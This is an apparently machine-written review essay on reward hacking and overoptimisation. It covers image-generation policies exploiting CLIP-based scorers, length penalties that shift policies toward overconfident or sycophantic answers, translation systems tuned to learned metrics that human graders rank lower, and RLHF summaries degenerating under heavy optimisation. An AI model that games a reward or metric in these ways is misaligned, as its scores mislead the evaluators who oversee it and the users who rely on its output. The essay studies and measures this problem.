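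Their own method replaces the reward model with a list of 20 written criteria, or *rubrics*. A vision-language model estimates the probability that an image meets each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of these probabilities. The team fitted the weights to just 256 human comparisons. Policies trained this way improved on both benchmarks.

### Which gains survived

The table collects the re-scored gains. "Survives" means only that an independent scorer also found a gain. The papers rarely give both gains on a common scale, so it is usually impossible to tell whether the gain shrank. Where a cell gives two numbers for one benchmark, they are for short and long prompts. Changes are in points on each benchmark's own scale.

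| Paper | What the policy or decoder optimised | Independent result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Harmlessness and helpfulness, with MAESTRO | Still ahead under held-out reward models | Lead survives |
| Lee and colleagues | The same rewards, with RiC | Falls well behind methods trained by reinforcement learning | Collapses |
| Lee and colleagues | Mostly harmlessness, on HH-RLHF, all methods | Both held-out scores fall | Reverses |
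| Chittepu and colleagues | Helpfulness minus priced harm | Safer according to Beaver; almost no change from GPT-4o-mini | Survives under one scorer, nearly vanishes under the other |
| Wang and colleagues | HPSv2 | Three reward models up; UniGenBench −2.5, T2I-CompBench −1.4 | Survives under reward models, reverses on benchmarks |
| Wang and colleagues | HPSv2 and CLIP | UniGenBench +0.5, T2I-CompBench +1.0 | Survives |
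| Wang and colleagues | UnifiedReward | UniGenBench +2.3, T2I-CompBench +2.0 | Survives, with darkened images |
| Wang and colleagues | A judge's pairwise choices | UniGenBench +8.2, T2I-CompBench +3.7 | Survives |
| Hong and colleagues | HPS | WISE +0.08; scores for matching the prompt fall | Survives on one measure, reverses on others |
| Hong and colleagues | An object detector | WISE +0.05; preference and beauty scores fall | Survives on one measure, reverses on others |
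| Kao and colleagues | HPSv3 | TIIF +3.5 and +1.6; UniGenBench++ −2.2 and −1.4 | Survives on one benchmark, reverses on the other |
| Kao and colleagues | PickScore | TIIF +3.0 and +3.4; UniGenBench++ 0.0 and +0.4 | Survives on one benchmark, about vanishes on the other |
| Kao and colleagues | Rubrics fitted to HPSv3's data | TIIF +6.3 and +5.2; UniGenBench++ +1.7 and +2.9 | Survives |
| Kao and colleagues | Rubrics fitted to PickScore's data | TIIF +5.5 and +6.3; UniGenBench++ +1.4 and +3.7 | Survives |

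The table can't show how often published gains survive re-scoring, because its five papers are not a random sample. Each introduces a method and reports tests that favour it, and most of the rows in which a gain reverses are for a rival method or a baseline. The table does show that the same policy can pass one independent check and fail another. This happened in five of the fourteen rows, or six counting the gain that vanished on one benchmark.

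Policies trained on a judge's choices or on rubrics did best, but some of that advantage may come from the reward resembling the test. Rubric rewards use a vision-language model to check whether an image meets explicit criteria, and UniGenBench does much the same. Wang and colleagues also generated their training prompts with the same procedure used for UniGenBench's. Pref-GRPO's gain was less than half as large on T2I-CompBench as on UniGenBench.

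Kao and colleagues also asked 30 people to choose the best of four images for each of 20 prompts. The images came from the original generator, a policy trained on an ordinary reward model, a policy trained on an older rubric method, and their new method. People picked the new method's image 44.8% of the time, against 25% expected by chance. The reported margin of error, about four points either way, matches what 600 independent votes would give. Votes on the same 20 prompts aren't independent, so the real uncertainty is larger, but the preference is strong enough that it probably isn't due to chance.

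### How independent is a held-out reward model?

PickScore and the aesthetic score both rated the oversaturated pictures favourably. Wang and colleagues call their three held-out scorers independent because none had served as a training reward, but these two are built on CLIP, as is HPSv2, the reward that the policy had exploited. HPSv2 and PickScore are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, and the aesthetic score comes from a small network that takes CLIP's output as input.

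A shared base model can't be the whole explanation, because ImageReward's score also rose and it is built on a different vision-language model, BLIP. ImageReward was also trained on people's choices between images, and people may often choose by appearance without checking whether the picture contains four apples or five. Scorers with different architectures can learn the same bias from similar labels.

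Hong and colleagues tested directly for a shared blind spot. They assembled 202 pairs of images, in which one image was sound and the other had a visible defect, such as a duplicated limb or a warped tennis racket. They then counted how often a scorer preferred the sound image, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Scorer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ImageReward | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | 65% |
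| Object detector | 58% |
| Prompt-matching model | 56% |
| HPS | 53% |
| DeQA (image quality) | 51% |
| Aesthetic score | 42% |
| MANIQA (image quality) | 39% |

With 202 pairs, the standard error is at most about 3.5 points, so the bottom two scorers do seem to favour the defective images. The detector and the prompt-matching model gave tied scores on about 70% of pairs, so they mostly failed to detect the defect. A policy that drew extra limbs could pass a check by several of these scorers at once. The team's remedy, a vision-language model with a prompt tuned to look for such defects, reached 80%. Adding it to the HPS reward raised realism on WISE from 0.452 to 0.576 but lowered the beauty score.

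This kind of test shows whether two scorers fail on the same examples, which makes it more informative than the usual evidence of independence, a list of differences in training data and architecture. Measuring how often the scorers agree on ordinary outputs would not show this, since Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models agreed on such outputs but disagreed after optimisation. Agreement after optimisation is also ambiguous. The gain may be real, or both scorers may overrate the same thing, as in the earlier calculation with correlated errors. Disagreement is easier to interpret, because if two scorers are meant to measure the same quality but rank two systems in opposite orders, at least one of them is wrong.

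### Removing one bias can feed another

When developers find that a reward model overrates long answers, they usually correct it for length, confirm on a fixed set of responses that length no longer predicts the score, and then train with it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) argues that a reward model can pass this check while the policy trained on it shifts to exploiting something else.

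They trained a Llama model with three billion parameters against one of Skywork's reward models, subtracting a penalty for length:

reward = reward-model score − λ · (number of tokens / 100).

They ran the training with λ at 0, 4 and 8, using four random seeds for each. As the penalty rose, average responses shortened from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, stayed the same. But accuracy on TriviaQA, which asks for answers in the policy's own words, fell from 56% to 41%, while the policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its confidence also became less informative, as the chance that a correct answer carried higher stated confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused these changes.

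Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. They expect such shifts because a length penalty discourages hedging, and reward models treat unhedged answers as confident. The results fit that explanation, but some also fit a simpler one. At λ = 8, cutting 34 tokens adds 2.7 points of reward, and a policy under that much pressure may drop the reasoning that had helped it find the answer. A run that penalised stated confidence as well as length would help separate the two explanations.

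They prove, independently of this experiment, that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a correction that works from one that shifts the bias or goes too far, even if the score uses people's true preferences. Suppose a corrected reward model ignores length but still overrates a confident tone. If the starting policy always writes in the same tone, optimisation can't select for confidence and selects better answers instead. If the starting policy varies its tone widely, optimisation favours its most confident answers over its best. Both cases use the same reward model and fixed responses, so every benchmark result is the same even though the trained policies differ.

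Scoring the optimised policy's own outputs avoids this problem, which is a strong argument for the re-scoring described above. But a held-out reward model that also overrates confidence would still give the overconfident policy high scores. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend directly measuring the outputs' correctness, along with at least their length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They also recommend repeating the test with two different starting policies.

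They also re-tested a published length correction on five reward models. The correction estimates the part of each score that length predicts and subtracts it. Across all the responses to AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the average absolute correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n chooses between answers to a single prompt, and within prompts the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers. For three of them, this bias was stronger than their original length bias in either direction. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all five ended up favouring longer answers, and best-of-n accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one reward model. The correction had looked almost completely successful because the pooled correlation mixed differences between prompts with differences between answers to the same prompt.

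Published corrections seldom include enough evidence to rule this out. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on reducing such biases. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the fall appeared only in the new tests. Another twelve evaluated the optimised policy and found a gain, but did not report what happened to the other relevant features. The remaining thirteen did not measure the effect on the policy's quality.

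It is hard to predict which feature a policy will exploit next. In 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posters whom other users had judged to be in the wrong, answers that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. The rate of sycophantic answers did not change significantly in the training experiment, although this difference in length suggests that penalising length would encourage sycophancy. Measuring a chosen set of features can rule out a shift only in those features.

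## Translation systems tuned to a metric and graded by professionals

In 2016 Google used reinforcement learning to raise a neural translation system's BLEU, a score based on how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. According to *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, BLEU on English to French rose from 40.35 to 41.16. Human raters scored 500 sentences on a scale from 0 to 6, giving the system an average of 4.46 before this training and 4.44 after it. The rise in BLEU was modest, so the raters could have missed a slight improvement, but their average score did not increase.

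BLEU is a crude target because it can treat a correct synonym as a mistake. Many researchers have since turned to learned metrics, which are neural networks that predict the score a person would give a translation. Two of the best known are Google's MetricX and the COMET family from Unbabel, a translation company. As Gehrmann pointed out, such metrics do much the same job as reward models. Developers use these metrics to choose outputs and also to report results. Unlike most alignment research, though, translation has a yearly contest, run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), in which people, many of them professional translators, grade the competing systems.

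Systems commonly use a metric to choose among their own translations in one of two ways. Quality-estimation (QE) reranking is best-of-n with a metric that scores each translation against the source text. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses a metric that compares a translation with a reference, normally a human translation. A new text has no reference, so the system's own samples stand in for one. Each candidate's score is

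score(yᵢ) = (1/n) · Σⱼ M(yᵢ, yⱼ),

where M(yᵢ, yⱼ) is the metric's score for candidate yᵢ when yⱼ serves as the reference. The winner is the candidate that agrees best with the others, according to the metric. With 128 candidates, the metric has to make 16,384 comparisons for every text.

### Choosing among 128 translations

Researchers who select translations with one metric often evaluate them with another, assuming this avoids bias. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) tested that assumption in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. For 14 language pairs, they had Gemini 1.0 Pro translate each source text 128 times, then used up to 17 metrics in turn to select one translation. The baseline was greedy decoding.

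The table shows the results of choosing with MetricX or its reference-free version, MetricX-QE. Lower MetricX scores are better because it measures errors, on a scale from 0 to 25, while higher is better for the other scorers.

| Scorer | Greedy decoding | Chosen by MetricX | Chosen by MetricX-QE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX (errors) | 1.58 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 82.3 | 85.5 | 84.4 |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | 76.8 | 79.0 | 78.3 |
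| COMET22 | 85.2 | 84.9 | 84.4 |
| BLEURT | 77.3 | 76.6 | 75.6 |
| BLEU | 26.4 | 18.1 | 17.6 |

Holding out XCOMET or CometKiwi would have confirmed the gain, but holding out COMET22 or BLEURT would have shown a small loss. The large drop in BLEU is hard to interpret because a good translation can use different words from the reference.

Kovacs and colleagues then had human raters grade translations of 400 sampled source segments for each of six language pairs: English into German, Hindi, Malayalam, Swahili and Hausa, and Chinese into English. A rater marked every error in a translation, and the errors added up to a penalty between 0 and 25. The same rater graded all the translations of a segment, so a strict rater could not disadvantage one system.

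Choosing translations by a single metric did not generally beat greedy decoding. The study tested 24 combinations of a single metric and a language pair, and in at least four, raters found the chosen translations significantly worse. Fewer than one such result would be expected by chance. Raters also judged the translations chosen with MetricX-QE worse than greedy decoding overall, although six other learned metrics had scored them higher. Higher scores from metrics not used in the selection were therefore not enough to establish a gain.

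An ensemble did better. It ranked the 128 candidates under each of several metrics and took the one with the best average rank. The most successful version mixed learned metrics from different families with word-overlap scores such as BLEU. It beat greedy decoding (p < 0.001) and came first in five of the six language pairs. The variety of metrics seems to have mattered, since a two-step combination of MetricX-QE and MetricX did worse than greedy decoding on all three kinds of Chinese text, whereas the mixed ensemble beat greedy decoding on two of them. As with ensembles of reward models, combining metrics that share a bias doesn't correct that bias.

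The error marks suggest what went wrong when translations were chosen by a single metric. On Chinese user reviews, choosing by MetricX cut the penalty for clumsy English from 0.51 to 0.22 but raised the penalty for inaccuracy from 1.23 to 2.36. In one case, a seller is asked whether an order has been shipped and replies "not yet". Choosing by either MetricX or XCOMET-XXL led to a version in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. The rater gave that version 10 penalty points for inaccuracy, but MetricX scored it better than the correct greedy translation. CometKiwi23-XXL and COMET22 scored it worse, so a mixed ensemble can avoid such a choice.

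Kovacs and colleagues suggest that MBR decoding may favour such mistakes because metrics like MetricX compare candidates only with one another, without using the source. If many samples contain the same fluent error, they raise each other's scores. That can't be the full explanation, because MetricX-QE does use the source, and raters judged the translations it selected to be no better.

### Why earlier raters preferred these methods

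Several studies from 2022 and 2023 found that people preferred MBR or QE decoding to greedy decoding. Kovacs and colleagues think the difference is mainly due to the underlying translation systems. In the earlier work, raters placed professional reference translations above the greedy output, but in the 2024 study, Gemini's greedy output beat the references in all six language pairs. Older systems often wrote awkwardly, so selecting translations with a metric that rewarded fluency could improve them a lot. Once the greedy output is fluent, the metric's mistakes about accuracy can outweigh the remaining gains.

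The simple model of lucky errors described earlier supports the same conclusion. In that model, half the proxy gain was real because quality and error had equal variance. If better systems produce candidates whose quality has half the standard deviation (a quarter of the variance), and the metric's errors stay the same size, only a fifth of the gain is real. But the model cannot explain translations that are worse than greedy decoding. To produce those, the metric must systematically overrate some kind of bad translation, as it did with the fluent but inaccurate ones.

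Kovacs and colleagues considered two other explanations. The test texts included speech transcripts and social media posts, which were rare in the metrics' training data, but the type of text had no clear effect on the results. They also estimated how metrics that lacked a human test would have done and found none likely to change the result much. The study could have tested the explanation based on better systems directly by running the same raters and metrics on an older, weaker system. It used only Gemini 1.0 Pro, with one rater per translation, so that explanation is plausible but untested.

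### Metric interference

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, use the term metric interference for cases where the same metric, or a related one, both shapes a system's output and grades it. To see how this distorts the scores of individual translations, they first replaced Tower-v2, a translation model with 7 billion parameters, with its 70-billion-parameter version. This gave them an improvement that did not rely on a metric, for comparison. They then used COMET to choose among 20 candidates from the small model. In both cases, they compared the change in a translation's COMET score with the change in its chrF, which measures overlapping sequences of characters.

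With the larger model, the two scores moved in the same direction for more than 70% of the English–Chinese translations. Choosing translations by COMET raised their COMET scores by almost 2 points on average even when their chrF stayed exactly the same. When two ordinary systems differ by that much, people prefer the higher-scoring one about 95% of the time. Choosing by BLEURT instead also inflated the COMET scores, though by less. The correlation between BLEURT and COMET is 0.75, so a team that optimised one and reported the other would still have overstated its gain.

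ChrF is a weak measure on its own because it may undervalue good translations that use unusual words. Pombal and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with human scores from the 2024 WMT contest and found the same distortion. The system they examined, a Tower-v2 model that used COMET for MBR decoding, had come first in all 11 language pairs in that year's automatic ranking, but human graders did not rank it first in all of them.

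Language models acting as judges had the same problem. Choosing Chinese–English translations with Prometheus 2, an open judge model, raised the average score Prometheus gave them from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered their COMET score from 81.58 to 80.78.

Using a metric to choose training data did less damage than using one to choose outputs. Pombal and colleagues fine-tuned a small Gemma model on 80,000 translations selected with CometKiwi from a pool of 10 million. The model did better than one trained on a random sample under all nine scorers, and its BLEU rose from 21.70 to 26.16. Choosing outputs with COMET had lowered BLEU from 44.46 to 40.21. Agreement between such different scorers makes the benefit of filtering more credible. It doesn't show which filter is best, because each metric's highest score went to the model trained on data selected with that metric.

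Their proposed correction, MintAdjust, tries to recover the score that COMET would have given without the interference. It works in three steps:

1. Collect translations from a system that did not use COMET, and score them with COMET and several other metrics.
2. Train a statistical model to predict the COMET score from the other metrics' scores.
3. Apply that model to the suspect system, and use the predicted COMET score in place of the real one.

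The correction needs no human marks. The team tested it by measuring how well each metric matched people's confidence that one system was better than another, in comparisons involving the suspect system. A perfect match scores 1. The correction barely changed COMET's score, from 0.8277 to 0.8278, and raised it slightly among the strongest systems, from 0.6775 to 0.6846. Another version reached 0.8656, but it was the best of 18 variants tried on the same data, so that figure is probably too high.

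Without correction, XCOMET scored 0.8199 and MetricX 0.8219, slightly below COMET, even though the suspect system had used COMET to choose its output. In this test, switching to another learned metric would not have brought the evaluation closer to people's judgements.

### The 2025 contest

In 2025, WMT's organisers had 60 systems to compare, too many for people to grade them all, so they first ranked them automatically. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) describe the method, AutoRank, in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*. For most language pairs, it averaged the scores of MetricX, XCOMET, CometKiwi and two language-model judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A, then rescaled the result so that the best system got 1. They warned that the ranking might favour systems that rerank their output. They added that averaging would only partly help, because learned metrics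 often agree with one another and some entrants might have optimised against the language-model judges too.

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports human grades for translation systems in 16 language pairs. For most pairs, graders marked errors and then gave each passage a score from 0 to 100. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system, had led the automatic ranking in 15 of the 16 pairs, but human graders placed it in the top group in only three (Czech to Ukrainian, English to Italian and English to Korean). They placed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, in the top group in 14.

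Shy's developers had used XCOMET-XXL as a training reward, along with DeepSeek V3 as a judge. AutoRank used neither, but it did use the smaller XCOMET-XL, and it gave its own two judges the same style of prompt that Shy's developers had given DeepSeek. Shy could therefore top the ranking without having trained on its exact scorers. On English to Czech, all three learned metrics scored Shy above Gemini, while both judges scored it slightly below. The human graders also scored Gemini higher, at 88.7 to Shy's 87.1.

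Much of Shy's improvement was still probably real. In WMT's separate category for open systems with no more than 20 billion parameters, Shy reached the winning group in 10 language pairs, more than any other entry. In the 13 pairs where it led AutoRank and human graders scored translations out of 100, it trailed the best machine system by a median of 3.2 points. The gap was 8.5 points for English to Estonian and 14.4 for English to Icelandic.

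Results for English to Egyptian Arabic were far worse. Graders gave Shy an average of 3.2 out of 100, compared with 77.0 for GPT-4.1, and the four systems that AutoRank placed highest all scored below 4. Kocmi and colleagues note that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety, when asked for Egyptian, and that quality-estimation metrics would probably not detect this error because they usually aren't given the target language. The judges' prompts did name the target language, but GPT-4.1, as a judge, still gave Shy 75.0.

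Cohere's two entries come closest to a controlled comparison. CommandA is a general-purpose model, and CommandA-WMT is the same model with extra preference tuning, a reasoning step and MBR decoding. In the table, a lower AutoRank is better. An outcome counts as clear if the two systems' ranges of possible human ranks do not overlap.

| Language pair | AutoRank, CommandA → CommandA-WMT | Human score, CommandA → CommandA-WMT | Outcome |
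|---|---|---|---|
| English to Czech | 8.8 → 3.6 | 76.4 → 82.6 | Survives |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 4.6 → 1.3 | 86.4 → 88.7 | Survives |
| English to Ukrainian | 7.4 → 3.9 | 84.0 → 86.3 | Survives |
| English to Italian | 8.4 → 2.6 | 73.2 → 75.5 | No clear difference |
| English to Korean | 6.0 → 2.9 | −4.7 → −4.3 (error points) | No clear difference |
| Czech to German | 4.8 → 2.1 | 86.8 → 85.6 | Reverses |
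| English to Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 → 4.1 | 74.0 → 34.6 | Reverses |

The table leaves out Maasai, where hardly any translation was usable. The automatic ranking shows a sizeable improvement in all seven cases, and human graders clearly confirmed it in three. The size of the automatic gain doesn't indicate which improvements the graders confirmed. The comparison can't show which change to CommandA was responsible, because all the changes were made at once.

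Some other systems that reranked their output fell in rank, while others rose. Counting only the machine systems that people graded, In2x, which used MBR decoding, fell from second to twelfth on English to Japanese and from second to a tie for tenth on Japanese to Chinese. Laniqo used both MBR and QE and fell from tenth to eighteenth and last on English to Italian. Algharb also used both but rose from fourth to first on English to Chinese and from sixth to second on English to Ukrainian. These are among the largest moves, and some movement is inevitable because other systems rise when Shy falls. Still, Algharb's results show that reranking with a metric doesn't prove that a system's score is inflated.

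The human scores are noisy. On passages that several people graded, the correlation between graders ranged from 0.17 for Maasai to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, and it was only 0.23 for English to Chinese. Some graders of Serbian cut a system's score heavily for using the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, while others barely lowered it. A difference of a point or two between systems deserves little weight, but noise can't explain the result for Egyptian Arabic, where the graders agreed closely.

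### What changed in 2026

For its 2026 contest, WMT (2026) decided not to publish a preliminary automatic ranking. It also planned to stop using automatic scores to choose which systems people would grade. Instead, people would grade every system except obviously broken ones.

One 2026 entry consisted of translations that a metric had selected from other systems' output. For *In the Blind*, Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) needed substitutes for missing human references, so they had seven models translate 3,277 documents and scored the results with MetricX, CometKiwi and XCOMET. Their first method combined the rankings from MetricX and CometKiwi. A language-identification program flagged 154 of the translations it selected as being in the wrong language, though nine were false alarms in which Indonesian was mistaken for Malay. Of 198 translations into Kazakh, 51 were in Russian. Of 198 into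 Belarusian, 50 were in Ukrainian and 13 in Russian.

When the team compared the leading candidates with each other, as in MBR decoding, 87 flagged documents remained, because several candidates in the same wrong language can raise each other's scores. Subtracting a penalty for the wrong language removed all of them, which worked because the team already knew which fault to look for.

WMT's human graders scored the corrected selection on a scale of 0 to 100. The entry was competitive with the strongest systems where the selector had kept a frontier model's translation, but scored up to 17 points lower than them where it had not. The candidate pool always included GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but 55% of the final choices came from open models.

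Kanojia and colleagues also explain how a metric can look reliable and still be bad at selecting translations. Over all the candidates, the three metrics' scores had correlations of 0.79 to 0.87 with one another, mainly because all three scored usable translations above broken ones. The team then took the translation that people had rated best for each of 1,409 paragraphs from the 2025 contest. Among these, the correlation with human scores was 0.50 for MetricX, 0.17 for XCOMET and 0.07 for CometKiwi. A selector mostly has to choose between good candidates, and the metrics were least informative about those.

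Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, reached a similar result. They drew eight translations at random for each of about 200 English texts from the 2025 contest and tested how often each scorer picked the one people liked best. Guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. Learned metrics succeeded 14% to 18% of the time for Chinese and 11% to 18% for Russian. Gemini 3.5 Flash, comparing the translations two at a time, succeeded 20% of the time for Chinese and 36% for Russian. Part of this gap may arise because some of the 2025 systems had been tuned to raise such metric scores. Gemini may also have recognised and favoured the style of an earlier Gemini model among the candidates.

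Developers are switching to language-model judges for their published results too. *North Small Translate* (2026), on a Cohere translation model, says that XCOMET and MetricX no longer correlate well with human evaluation and reports scores from GPT-5.6 Sol. But Wu and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash to choose which translations to submit, and some 2025 entrants had trained on judge scores. A judge that grades such systems is open to the same interference as the metrics it replaced.

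### How far this carries over to alignment

Translation should be an easy case for a learned scorer, because the source text determines most of what a good translation must say and a professional can point to the words that are wrong. There is no comparable standard for how cautious medical advice should be or whether a story is moving, so reward models for chat learn from labels that people dispute more. They also have no reference answer to compare a response with.

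The optimisation in the decoding experiments was also mild. Choosing one of 128 samples by any rule moves the output distribution by less than 5 nats of KL divergence, while some of the simulated reinforcement-learning runs described earlier moved it by more than 200. For both reasons, gains on a chat reward model would probably hold up less well than gains on a translation metric.

The gap could also be smaller in alignment. Answers to an open question vary more in quality than a strong system's translations of one sentence, so selection has more real improvement to find. But the answers also vary more in length, tone and formatting, which gives a policy more ways to raise its score without helping anyone. A translator can't double the length of a sentence without obviously adding content that isn't in the source. The percentages from translation are therefore a poor guide to the size of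 the gap in alignment, which isn't certain to be larger.

The decline between the 2022 studies and the 2024 study may be the more useful warning. If Kovacs and colleagues are right, selection stopped helping because the translations improved until the remaining differences were too fine for the metrics to measure, which could happen even if the metrics got no worse. Chat models are improving too, so a reward model that once helped select better answers could stop doing so even if its accuracy on an old benchmark stayed the same.

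## Human ratings of summarisers and chat assistants

A few teams have asked people to judge policies trained on a reward model, though chat assistants have no yearly contest with professional graders. The oldest large study found a real gain, but also a limit to it.

### Summaries of Reddit posts

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They used RLHF with PPO, a KL penalty and about 65,000 comparisons by paid labellers.

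Labellers then compared the policies' summaries with those written by the posts' authors. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the authors' summaries. They preferred a 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries around 70% of the time, but these were also longer. A statistical correction for length lowered that figure to about 65%. Length explained about a third of the policy's lead over an imitation-trained model of the same size.

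The smaller of these policies had moved 18 nats from its starting point and the larger one 14. To see what happens at greater distances, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an earlier version of the reward model, each with a different KL penalty. With β at 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, policies trained on that reward model ended up 3.8, 9.4 and 19 nats from the start. The most extreme policy moved about 250 nats. Labellers thought light optimisation improved the summaries. Under heavier optimisation, the labellers' preference fell while the reward model's predicted preference kept rising, until the two were negatively correlated.

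At 250 nats, the summary of a post about a broken fridge began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???". Most of the other samples from this policy followed the same template, including a closing plea for help, though they still conveyed the rough gist of each post. Anyone who read two of them would have noticed the problem, so policies are more worrying when their quality has begun to fall but their text still looks normal.

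At 14 nats, where the team stopped optimising, the study's large reward model still judged between two summaries by the same policy about as well as one more labeller would. On pairs of summaries from the imitation-trained 6.7-billion-parameter model, it agreed with labellers 69.7% of the time. On pairs from the policy optimised against it, agreement fell to 62.3%. The labellers' agreement with one another also fell, from 70.8% to 60.4% (the second figure has a standard error of about six points), probably because the optimised summaries were harder for anyone to tell apart. This test would not detect a fault common to all of the optimised policy's summaries.

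Some weaknesses were visible before any optimisation. The team added "What should I do?" to the end of good summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people aren't asking for advice. The small reward model scored the version with the added question higher about two thirds of the time, while the large one scored the original higher about three quarters of the time.

Stiennon and colleagues also compared PPO with best-of-n. At the same average reward, labellers found the two about equally good, although PPO had moved the policy further in KL divergence. OpenAI later found something similar in simulations when it plotted gold scores against proxy scores.

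### InstructGPT

Two years later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to the varied requests that customers were sending to OpenAI's models. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time (±3 points), and 71% of the time (±4 points) when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples.

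The well-known comparisons with GPT-3 are weak evidence about the reward model, because GPT-3 had no training in following instructions. A better comparison is with a model of the same size that OpenAI had fine-tuned only on answers written by its labellers. Human raters preferred InstructGPT in 73.4% of those comparisons, which is still a large gain from the reward-model stage.

Most of these raters belonged to the team of about 40 contractors who had also produced the training data. Ouyang and colleagues therefore hired a second group who had supplied no training labels and had not taken the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. The team also split its labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four of them at a time. These models predicted the fifth group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were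 trained on. The policy had not simply learned the tastes of particular contractors, but the new raters came from the same hiring companies, so they may have shared broader tastes with the first group.

The contractors' criteria also changed, from putting helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data to putting truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. They also recorded specific faults, which are harder to confuse with general appeal than an overall preference is. On tasks such as summarising, where everything in the answer should come from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

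Ouyang and colleagues trained for 256,000 episodes (one response each) on about 31,000 prompts, with a KL penalty coefficient, β, of 0.02. They don't report the resulting KL divergence. Human ratings were best with β at around 0.01 to 0.02, and poor with no penalty or with β at 2. Training the smallest model for longer did not help. The team also used human ratings to choose the batch size and the final checkpoints. Choosing β by reward alone would favour the weakest penalty, where InstructGPT's human ratings were poor. Using human ratings to decide how far to optimise against the reward model is probably part of the reason the gain survived, although OpenAI did not run the comparison that would prove it.

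Reward-model training lowered the model's scores on several public tests, including the reading comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the training recovered much of the loss, but labellers' preferences hardly differed between the models trained with and without that text. Customers' requests were mostly for open-ended writing and brainstorming, so the raters had few chances to notice the difference.

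### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

InstructGPT was one policy trained on one reward model by a team with a large labelling budget. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested how much the result depends on the reward model. They used Meta's chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to generate 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Of the prompts, 7,000 came from real users and the rest from tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

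Nine popular reward models, most of them high scorers on RewardBench, then scored the same 128,000 responses. For each prompt, the response a reward model scored highest became the "chosen" response. The "rejected" response came from a randomly drawn position in that model's ranking, and the position was the same for all nine models. Frick and colleagues used DPO to train a separate copy of the Llama model on each set of pairs, so the copies differed only in which reward model's scores had determined the pairs.

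The team then put the trained policies on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The policies were compared with one another, the starting policy and two other Llama models. In six days in September 2024 they collected 12,190 votes, or about 2,000 per model. Arena scores come from a Bradley–Terry model and use a scale like that of chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. The last column below converts each score into an expected win rate against the starting policy, which scored 1178 (95% interval 1168 to 1187). The accuracy figures are for hard prompts and come from *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, the team's post about the same project.

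| Reward model | Agreement with human votes, hard prompts | Arena score of the trained policy (95% interval) | Expected win rate against the starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 1216 (1206–1226) | 55% |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 1209 (1199–1219) | 54% |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 1204 (1194–1212) | 54% |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 1200 (1191–1209) | 53% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 1189 (1181–1198) | 52% |
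| Skywork-8B | 62.4% | 1176 (1166–1185) | 50% |
| Skywork-27B | 56.6% | 1173 (1163–1182) | 49% |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 1173 (1163–1182) | 49% |
| Nemotron-340B | 59.3% | 1172 (1163–1180) | 49% |

Four of the nine policies clearly beat the starting policy. ArmoRM's policy may have improved slightly, but its interval overlaps the starting policy's. The other four finished about level with the starting policy or slightly below it. Each reward model gave high scores to the training set it was used to build, because the best of 16 responses outscores another ordinary sample about 94% of the time under any scorer. That 94% isn't directly comparable with the last column, because DPO won't have taught the policies to reproduce best-of-16 exactly. Meta had already trained the starting policy on human preferences, which left less room for improvement.

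Training on Athene-RM-70B's choices closed about three quarters of the gap between the small model and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which is almost nine times larger and scored 1228 in the same contest. Larger reward models did not reliably produce better policies. The largest, Nemotron, produced the lowest-scoring policy, and the policy trained with the smaller InternLM2 reward model scored 31 points higher than the one trained with the 20-billion-parameter version.

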